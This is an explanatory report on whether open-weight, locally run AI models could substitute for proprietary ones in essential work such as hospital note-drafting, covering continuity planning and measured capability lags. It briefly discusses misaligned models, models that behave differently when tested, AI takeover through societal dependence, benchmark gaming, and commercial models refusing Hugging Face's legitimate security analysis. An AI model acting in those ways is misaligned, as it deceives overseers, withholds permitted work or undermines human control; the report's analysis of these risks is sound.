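# Open-weight models and locally run computing as a fallback for essential AI functions

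## What a fallback for AI would have to do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A proprietary, or closed, model stays on machines that its developer or the developer's partners control, and customers reach it over the internet. Hospitals, banks, software firms and governments now use a small number of proprietary models for necessary work. If a supplier stopped serving its model, or kept serving it but the output could no longer be trusted, they would need a fallback, meaning a substitute that restores enough of the work to get by. Open-weight models are the main candidate. Whether they would be adequate depends on the models, and at least as much on the machines, staff and time that an organisation can find when the supplier fails.

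### Models, weights and inference

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, or parameter, and the largest models have a trillion or more of these.

Training sets the weights. Software runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

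Inference means running the trained model. The software splits the user's text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and passes them through the network, which computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a note of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens take as much computation to produce as the visible ones. An organisation that downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference on every token.

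Weights are also only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and links to other applications, whereas GPT-5 is a model. A downloaded file of weights does not include an agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and permissions. It usually does not come with the training data either. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Users can run and modify such a model without the recipe, but they cannot rebuild it and will have a harder time tracing a hidden flaw to its origin.

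### Who can change, watch or switch off a model

A customer can buy a proprietary service, rent an open-weight model on a third party's servers, or run an open-weight model on its own hardware, which may be servers in the building (on-premises) or a laptop or phone (on-device). These arrangements can look identical to the user, but different parties control them.

| | Proprietary service | Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
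|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The developer, for every customer at once | The host, for its own customers | The user |
| Who can watch its use | The developer or its cloud partner | The host | The user |
| Who can switch it off | The developer, its cloud partner, or a government with power over them | The host, or a government with power over it; the customer can take the same weights elsewhere | The user, or someone who cuts the power or seizes the machine |

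The right-hand column rests on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. A platform such as GitHub can remove its copy, as Bengio and colleagues note, but anyone who has stored the file still has it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe releases as one-directional: a company can open a closed model later, and cannot close an open one. They list the developer's loss of sight as a risk, since a developer that cannot see how people use its model cannot detect misuse either. For a hospital that fears losing its supplier, the same property is most of the appeal. (Z.AI, which wrote the framework jointly with the governance group Concordia AI, is itself a developer of open-weight models.)

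Organizations that run their own models take on extra work in exchange for control, much of it maintenance. The host of a closed model can send a fix to every customer, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish one and hope that people install it. However, a closed model's host could spread a fault or a deliberate alteration just as fast as a fix. Organizations running their own models also have to handle tasks that a closed supplier includes in its service, such as the paperwork for American health-privacy law. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which advocates open models, attributes this to the tooling around the models rather than their ability.

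### What counts as essential

Continuity planning prepares an organisation to keep its necessary work going through a disruption. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the rules for American federal agencies in its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024). The directive defines a mission essential function as work that directly accomplishes the organisation's lasting mission and cannot be put off, even in an emergency. Such a function need not run all the time, but it must run when someone needs it. An essential supporting activity is internal work, such as keeping the computers running, without which the function would fail. An external dependency is a vital service from a partner outside the organisation's authority, such as an AI model rented over the internet. For external dependencies, the directive advises only considering how resilient the partner is, for instance by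 asking whether it has a continuity plan.

Each essential function has a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest it can be interrupted before the mission suffers unacceptable damage. The recovery time objective is a narrower measure, which the glossary entry *RTO* from NIST, the American standards institute, defines as how long an information system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's mission suffers. The recovery point objective is the point before the disruption to which the organisation can restore its data.

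Federal agencies must be able to resume all essential functions within 12 hours of activating a continuity plan, and sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations return. These requirements do not bind private hospitals or banks. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024), which is also written for organisations outside the federal government, leaves the choice of measures to each organisation and notes that healthcare and banking have their own continuity requirements. The federal figures still give a sense of scale. A fallback that takes a week to set up or can run only for a weekend would not meet them.

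Many American hospitals already use AI to draft clinical notes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) counted 1,744 of the 2,784 American hospitals on Epic's records software, or 62.6%, as adopters in June 2025. The count includes hospitals whose parent system was still installing a tool, so actual use was probably lower. Three products made up more than 80% of the installations, so a fault in one of them could affect hundreds of hospitals at once.

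*Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scribe used in the public health service of Alberta, Canada. A doctor records the consultation. A speech-recognition model transcribes it, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, and the doctor checks and edits the draft before pasting it into the patient's record. By August 2026 staff were recording about 25,000 sessions a month.

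The mission essential function here is treating patients. Keeping records supports that function, and having AI draft the notes is one way to keep them. If the model suddenly became unavailable, doctors would type the notes themselves and lose the time the tool saves, which emergency physicians in one survey put at a median of 16 to 30 minutes a shift. That would be a nuisance, but a hospital could probably manage for weeks.

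A hospital becomes less able to tolerate interruptions as it reorganises its work around the tool. Suppose it books more patients into each shift because the tool saves time, and a second model now checks every note for a missed allergy or a wrong dose, work that a pharmacist used to do. An interruption of a few days would then leave a backlog of unchecked prescriptions and too few people to go through it. The hospital would no longer have the means to work without the software, even though the software had not improved. Alberta has not gone that far, since a doctor still reviews each draft.

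Control was also divided in Alberta's pilot. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the notes from within a private cloud, and all recordings and text stayed behind the health service's firewall. The service could therefore control who read the notes, but the model could still be withdrawn because its weights were proprietary. The service has since moved mainly to Anthropic's Claude models, which are also proprietary. The switch required a configuration change but no re-engineering. The related open-source version, Berta, can run a local model on a single workstation, though Vaid and colleagues know of no other organisation that has kept it in use.

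### Six ways to lose a proprietary system

The simplest kind of loss is an outage, when the supplier's servers or the network between them and the customer fails. A legal withdrawal happens when a government forbids the supplier to offer a model, or when the supplier leaves a country to avoid its rules. Refusal to serve affects only some people or requests, while the model keeps working for others. For example, Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models, reports in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that commercial models blocked its requests when it tried to analyse the logs of an attack on its own systems.

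Staff can generally tell when an AI system is down, has been withdrawn or refuses a request, because they see an error message or a refusal and know that they need something else. A supplier could quietly answer some requests with a weaker model, so the problem is not always obvious. On the whole, though, the system is unavailable in these cases, and ordinary continuity planning handles that fairly well.

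A system can also become untrustworthy while it runs as usual, with the hospital still receiving notes that are fluent and mostly correct. An outsider may break into the supplier and alter the model or its hidden instructions. The owner may abuse its position, for instance by making the model give advice that favours the owner's interests. Or the model may be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, without any human wrongdoer.

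People might not notice a problem quickly. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend before the company caught them by correlating faint signals in its security data. It found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models, but they had gained the kind of access that can make tampering possible. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, though no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Their evidence on misalignment is less reassuring, because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

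The continuity terms fit these quiet failures badly. Maximum tolerable downtime counts from when service stops, and here service does not stop. The more important measure is how long the hospital acts on bad output before anyone objects. The recovery point becomes the hard part, because someone has to decide how far back the notes are suspect and then re-check them from that date. Even a good substitute on standby does not help in the meantime.

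### What would have to be true for substitutes to help

This kind of dependence is a premise in one argument about AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over society against people's wishes. According to the argument, a society that cannot feed, heal or defend itself without AI cannot switch it off without serious harm, so it has little leverage if the systems turn against it. The reply is that people could switch off the suspect systems and run substitutes under their own control.

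Tse and colleagues make a milder claim of the same sort when they credit open-weight models with reducing dependence on any single point of failure. But the existence of a substitute settles very little. For the reply to work for a given function, six conditions have to hold together:

1. The substitute must be capable enough. This is a lower bar than matching the original. In the case of Alberta's notes, the alternative to beat is a tired doctor with a keyboard.
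2. The organisation must have hardware that can run it, with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to produce tokens at the pace of the work.
3. There must be enough total capacity. One hospital can rent spare servers on a bad day. If all the customers of a large supplier try it in the same week, they compete for the same chips, and the failed supplier's own chips may be out of reach.
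4. The substitute must be independent of the original's flaws. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a system and its backup fail for the same reason. One route to it is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which may pass on faults along with skills. Another is shared ancestry: Tse and colleagues warn that when a few open models sit beneath many applications, an unresolved flaw in one can produce failures across all of them.
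5. The switch must be timely. The time to notice the problem, plus the time to decide, plus the time to get the substitute working, has to come to less than the function can tolerate. Hugging Face ended up doing its analysis with an open-weight model on its own machines, and its advice to others is to have one vetted and ready beforehand.
6. Supply must continue. A downloaded model does not expire, but its knowledge goes stale, and the attackers it may have to help defend against will be using newer ones.

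How much each condition matters depends on the kind of loss. In a six-hour outage, speed matters most, and future releases of open models make no difference. A permanent legal withdrawal with some notice leaves time to choose and test a substitute, and continued supply then matters far more. If the original model is misaligned, independence matters most. A substitute with the same fault would leave the hospital worse off than if its doctors typed their own notes, because everyone would believe the problem was solved.

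## How far open-weight models trail proprietary ones

If proprietary models became unavailable, the most capable model left would be an open-weight one, about as good as the best proprietary models were some months earlier. This lag is the usual measure of how much capability users would lose by switching to open models. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

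### Counting in days

Take any test that gives each model a score. On day t, find the highest score among models whose weights are public. Then find s, the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as well. The lag is the difference:

lag on day t = t − s

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to releases since May 2024. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model that Anthropic had released on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out, so s stayed at 1 September while t advanced.

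The lag climbs slowly, then drops suddenly when a better open model arrives. Suppose a record-setting open model comes out every 100 days, each 64 days behind proprietary models at release. The lag grows from 64 days to 164 before the next release resets it, and averages 114, which is the lag at release plus half the interval. An organisation can't choose the day its supplier fails, so the average is a better number for planning than the lag at release, which is the lowest value.

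Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, trailed proprietary models by 175 days when its weights came out on 1 December. Some earlier models had smaller gaps at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days, 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days, January 2025) and Kimi K3 (95 days, summer 2026).

This definition measures how long ago proprietary models first had the abilities of today's best open model. It does not predict when open models will reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure until it happens. The backward-looking measure is the useful one for a fallback, because an organisation that loses its supplier has to use the open models that already exist.

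The lag in days is a poor measure of the gap in ability, though. On 3 December the proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used. Kimi was 31 points below it, and Ergo was 14 points below Kimi. The two gaps are nearly equal in time, at 93 and 84 days, because the frontier moved much faster in the autumn than in the summer. A three-month lag in December therefore meant more than twice as much lost ability as it had at the end of the summer.

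### Putting different tests on one scale

Measuring how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones requires a score that means the same thing for models released years apart. An ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) can't provide one for long, because nearly every model fails it at first, and within a few years or even months the best models all get close to full marks. Also, few benchmarks have results for every model.

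Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this with a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumes that they produce a score as follows:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope a reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. As capability rises past difficulty, the score climbs steeply and then flattens towards 100%.

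Two models from the paper show why that helps. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On WinoGrande, an easy older benchmark whose difficulty the method sets at 0 and slope at 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so the models look fairly similar. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.5, the predictions are 29% and 54%. The method fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a model tested only on the second gets a higher capability estimate than the same score on the first would give it.

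Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, now publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built from 41 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so it needs two fixed points. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, these are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same two models are 0.84 apart in the original units, so one original unit is worth about 24 ECI points. The index Raschka used, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is also based on item response theory but has its own scale.

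A weakness of the method is that it reduces each model's capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models' capabilities can't be fully described this way, and the errors in their formula's predictions show this. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An open model that is four months behind on the index could therefore match proprietary models on the tasks one hospital needs and be a year behind on those another needs.

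### The overall estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed proprietary ones on the ECI by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, although Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best proprietary model for a while in the summer of 2024.

The next estimate, from May 2026, was an average lag of four months, or 8 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To test this, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average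 lag rose to six months.

Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, was at least half a year behind by late May. It scored 151.6 in the May data, below the 153.5 scored by Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025.

The gap in points also suggests that the lag is closer to six months than four. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months. The generous rule reasonably allows for noise in the scores, but someone planning a fallback wants to know how good the substitute probably is, and the rule shows only that it is not provably worse.

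A few open releases can change the figure quickly. On Mozilla's reading of the data, the ECI gap was 5 points by 1 September 2026, or a bit over four months at the same pace.

The American government's test results are fairly close to the stricter count. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June 2026, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

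### Cybersecurity

Models are tested most thoroughly on cybersecurity, mainly because governments worry about misuse. Cybersecurity also matters directly for a fallback, since a break-in at its supplier may be why an organisation is switching models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of mid-2026 tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart compiled code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

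AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack unaided. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 did, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. The cause matters for a fallback because a missing hacking skill would concern security teams, while trouble with long plans would affect any long piece of work.

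Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail proprietary ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's estimate matched the result from the short tasks, as it found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, in February.

Open models looked further behind three months later, in October 2026, when *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) compared models on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models with a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading proprietary models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

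These results conflict less than they seem to. AISI counted from one release date to another, which gives the lag at release. Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was no longer new. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed the model on 21 August, so it had been out for at least eight weeks by Epoch AI's count. Subtracting that time gives a lag at release of probably five months or less, well within AISI's range.

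In April two proprietary models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, which gave reason to expect a wider gap. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. By the autumn, GLM-5.3 was within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's scores but still five points behind Mythos Preview.

### From months to the length of a task

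One way to see how a four-month lag affects the jobs a model can do is to look at the length of tasks it can finish. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of mostly technical tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models trail proprietary ones by 4.4 months, while the horizon of proprietary models (the length of task they can handle) doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, which means the best proprietary models can handle tasks about 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours, so the corresponding open model would manage just under 7 hours.

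Mozilla's summary that either model can handle tasks under eight hours is too strong, because a model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of all eight-hour tasks. A hospital or bank would need a much higher success rate for most of its work. Opus 4.6 also dates from February 2026, and proprietary models have improved since, so the ratio between the two models' horizons is more useful than the hours themselves.

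The ratio between the two time horizons is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a close statistical link between capability on their scale (C) and METR's time horizons, with the horizon growing in proportion to e^(3.69C). The 8-point gap of early 2026 is about a third of a unit on that scale, which implies a ratio of 3.5. The 5-point gap of September implies 2.2. Mozilla's figure of 1.74 is lower than both, and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. A ratio between 2 and 3.5 seems a safer assumption, and would give an open model a horizon of three to six hours when the proprietary model's was twelve.

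### Tuning to public tests

All developers have a reason to train their models on tasks that closely resemble the public benchmarks their customers look at, and sometimes a benchmark's own questions end up in the training data. Both raise the score more than the model's ability. Open-weight developers may do this more than proprietary ones, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Epoch AI lists this possibility among the limits of its four-month estimate.

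In the spring of 2026, open models trailed proprietary ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. The makers of private benchmarks keep the questions secret, which makes them a partial check on the public results. The lag is the time between a proprietary model first reaching a given score on a benchmark, say 45%, and an open model reaching the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

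CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 point the same way. The table gives percentages for four of its benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
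| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The two software rows are more useful for comparison than the mathematics and science rows, where every model scores near the ceiling. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 36 behind on PortBench, CAISI's private one. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is only one benchmark, though, and the larger gap may reflect a real weakness in rewriting whole programs rather than tuning for the public benchmark.

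Some of the gap on private benchmarks may be an artefact of testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through an outside host instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results, and it still found a large shortfall. Leaks can also make proprietary models look further ahead than they are. This could have happened with FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems that usually counts as private, because OpenAI has had access to it.

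Results on new tasks are stronger evidence because nobody could have trained models for them. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get. None of the models met its standards reliably. Mantell and Stewart report that the proprietary models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even there. In a separate test, models answered questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months. The same page gives a lag of up to a year for models that fit on a consumer graphics card.

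The published averages probably understate the lag on unfamiliar work by at least a couple of months. An organisation can check this for its own work by keeping a set of past tasks that have never been online and running both an open-weight and a proprietary model on them.

### Distillation and models that stay in the laboratory

Distillation shortens the lag. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory releases an advance and the others work out what it did and copy it, with help from distillation. Distillation can only start once outsiders can use the proprietary model, so part of the lag is the time it takes to collect the model's outputs and train on them. The lag might well grow if proprietary laboratories stopped selling their best models. Distillation probably also adds to the disagreement between tests. A model trained on a rival's answers should do best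 on the kinds of questions its developer asked the rival, and those are likely to overlap with the popular benchmarks.

The measured lag also leaves out models the laboratories have not released, which Raschka and Epoch AI both give as a reason their estimates may be too short. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the related model Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Counting from the end of training instead of release would make that lag 289 days, minus however long Amazon held Ergo back before publishing it.

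The gap between open models and a laboratory's unreleased model makes no difference to a hospital that loses its supplier, because the hospital never had the unreleased model. The gap matters more if the threat is the laboratory's own most advanced system, or someone who has stolen it. Defenders using open models would then be further behind their opponent than any public score indicates.

### Chinese and American open models

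The leading open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's count, in December 2026, two days after Ergo's release, the best American open-weight model trailed proprietary ones by 177 days, compared with 93 for the best Chinese one. The ECI shows a similar difference over a year earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8, while Qwen3-235B, released a month earlier by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.8. That five-point gap was equivalent to about four months at the time.

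An organisation that cannot use Chinese models because of the law, its contracts or its own security rules should therefore plan on a lag of about six months rather than three. Chinese models have not always led the open ones. Llama 3.1 405B, from an American company, was only 71 days behind at its release, and the lag for Chinese models alone was then noticeably longer than for open models as a whole.

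### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues make the most direct case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work), ran the benchmarks that people cared about in each, and measured how long open models took to match the proprietary model that opened the era. In reasoning, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release in September 2024. In agentic work, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

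Three data points are weak support for that trend, and the last depends on which model marks the start of the era. They chose Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is shorter than eight and a half months but well over half of that. Kimi K3 may have beaten Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

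AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, which fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, is better evidence that the gap is narrowing, because one team measured both figures with similar methods. Mozilla's fit to the METR data also suggests narrowing, with the time horizon of open models doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for proprietary ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

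Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December, but he did not believe the result. Across all 18 benchmarks that the company reports, he found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown somewhat. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same company's Progress Index.

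The other evidence that the gap is not closing is less striking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, but the two estimates used different methods and the first had a wide margin of error. On both private and public benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown by spring 2026.

On balance, the gap has narrowed in coding and probably in cybersecurity, where developers have put much of their effort. The gap in general ability shows no reliable trend. Most overall estimates since 2024 put open models two to six months behind, depending largely on how recently someone had released a good one.

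The gap in ability between open-weight and proprietary models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the ECI in April 2026, and in November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a rise of 15 points in under seven months, compared with about 8 on the earlier trend. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can shift old scores by a few points. But if the frontier is now moving nearly twice as fast, an organisation that falls back to a model three months behind it loses about as much ability as it would have lost by falling back six months in 2025.

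## Which essential tasks a somewhat weaker model can do

A hospital can't judge whether the open model it can still run is good enough for a particular job from how many months that model lags behind proprietary ones. A model that summarised discharge letters well enough in April will summarise them equally well in December, however much proprietary models have improved. But a security team using the same April model will be worse off by December if its attackers have switched to a newer one.

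### Fixed standards and contests

Summarising a record, sending a caller to the right department and filling in a standard form are tasks with a fixed standard, which does not rise as the best models improve. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's chance of success depends on its capability minus the difficulty of the task, C − D. For these tasks D stays constant while open models improve, so C eventually exceeds D by a comfortable margin. After that, open models' lag behind the best models makes little practical difference.

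In cyber defence and fraud detection, difficulty depends on the opponent, so D is roughly the capability of the opponent's model. If attackers always have the best proprietary model and defenders always have an open one 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, C − D stays at about minus a third of a unit, however much both models improve.

Making a basic chart is one task on which AI has crossed a fixed standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of models on Epoch AI's own office work. The best two models met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work, which Hong and colleagues count as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. But they had dropped chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the office now partly automates that step.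 In November an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Fable 5.1 on a general index. If it is also as good at charts, which doesn't follow from its index score, the office could keep automating that step even if it lost every proprietary supplier.

More than one model can probably already do a lot of everyday work. The AI commentator Mowshowitz argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that people notice the difference only on hard, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark therefore concentrates on fields where a better model is worth the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government work. That focus is sensible for tracking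 the frontier, but it means that tests of this kind overstate what an organisation with mostly routine work would lose by switching to a weaker model.

The choices people make when they have both kinds of model available also suggest that open-weight models produce usable output. OpenRouter passes requests on to many different models, and Mozilla found that eight of the service's ten most used models in August 2026, by tokens, had open weights. Low prices explain much of this, but customers are unlikely to pay even a low price for output they can't use. In Mozilla's developer survey, 17% of respondents listed poor model performance as a difficulty with open models, while 27% listed the cost of computing.

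Even when the standard for a task is fixed, the model may have to do more to meet it if an organisation changes how it works. When a doctor reviews every draft note, the model only has to produce drafts that are quicker to correct than to type from scratch. But if a hospital drops the review because its proprietary model has become so good, the fallback has to write notes that are right without correction. An organisation that relies on a weaker substitute therefore has to keep the checks the substitute needs, or be able to bring them back quickly.

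### Task-by-task comparisons

Open models come closest to proprietary ones on technical work that a computer can check. On Terminal-Bench, where a model does jobs by typing commands into a terminal, Mozilla gives 88.3 for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. Kimi K3 won on tests of writing programs, working with spreadsheets and researching on the web. On FrontierSWE, which uses real requests for software changes, it scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, so near parity is probably an optimistic estimate. CAISI's private test of rewriting whole programs showed a much larger gap for another open model, GLM-5.2.

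Kimi K3 did worse on professional knowledge work. On a benchmark called GDPval-AA v2 it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5. Elo is a rating system from chess, and it turns a difference in ratings, d, into an expected share of wins:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 92, the result is 1 / (1 + 0.589), or about 63%. If a user gave both models the same 100 jobs, a judge would be expected to prefer Fable's work in about 63 and that of Kimi, the open model, in about 37, counting a tie as half a win for each. The rating gap doesn't measure whether either answer was usable, because two excellent models and two poor ones can both be 92 points apart.

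The practical loss depends on how demanding the job is. Suppose that the quality of each model's work varies from job to job along a bell curve, with the same spread for both. A 63% win rate then puts the two averages 0.47 standard deviations apart, which has these consequences for a fixed standard:

| Proprietary model's work that meets the standard | Open model's work that meets it |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% |
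| 95% | 88% |
| 50% | 32% |

On the easiest job, the open model fails about four times as often, but failures are still rare. On the middle job, it fails one time in eight instead of one in twenty, and somebody has to catch the extra failures. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why the same 92 points could be a nuisance in one department and rule out the switch in another.

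Very long documents are a clearer weakness. In a test where the model must retrieve several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens (roughly 750,000 English words), Mozilla reports 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. Few clinical notes, calls or letters come near that length, but the documents in a large lawsuit can, and so might decades of records for a patient with a chronic illness. Users can work around the weakness by having search software pick out the relevant pages first, but then the model doesn't receive anything the search misses, which could be the one mention of an allergy. The comparison covers only one open and one closed model, neither of them the newest.

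The gap was widest on original mathematics. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. The system built on Kimi K3 solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. This was a single entry, so the software around Kimi may be partly to blame. Hospital staff also sometimes meet problems that nobody has solved before, and an average lag of a few months is a poor guide to how an open model would do on those.

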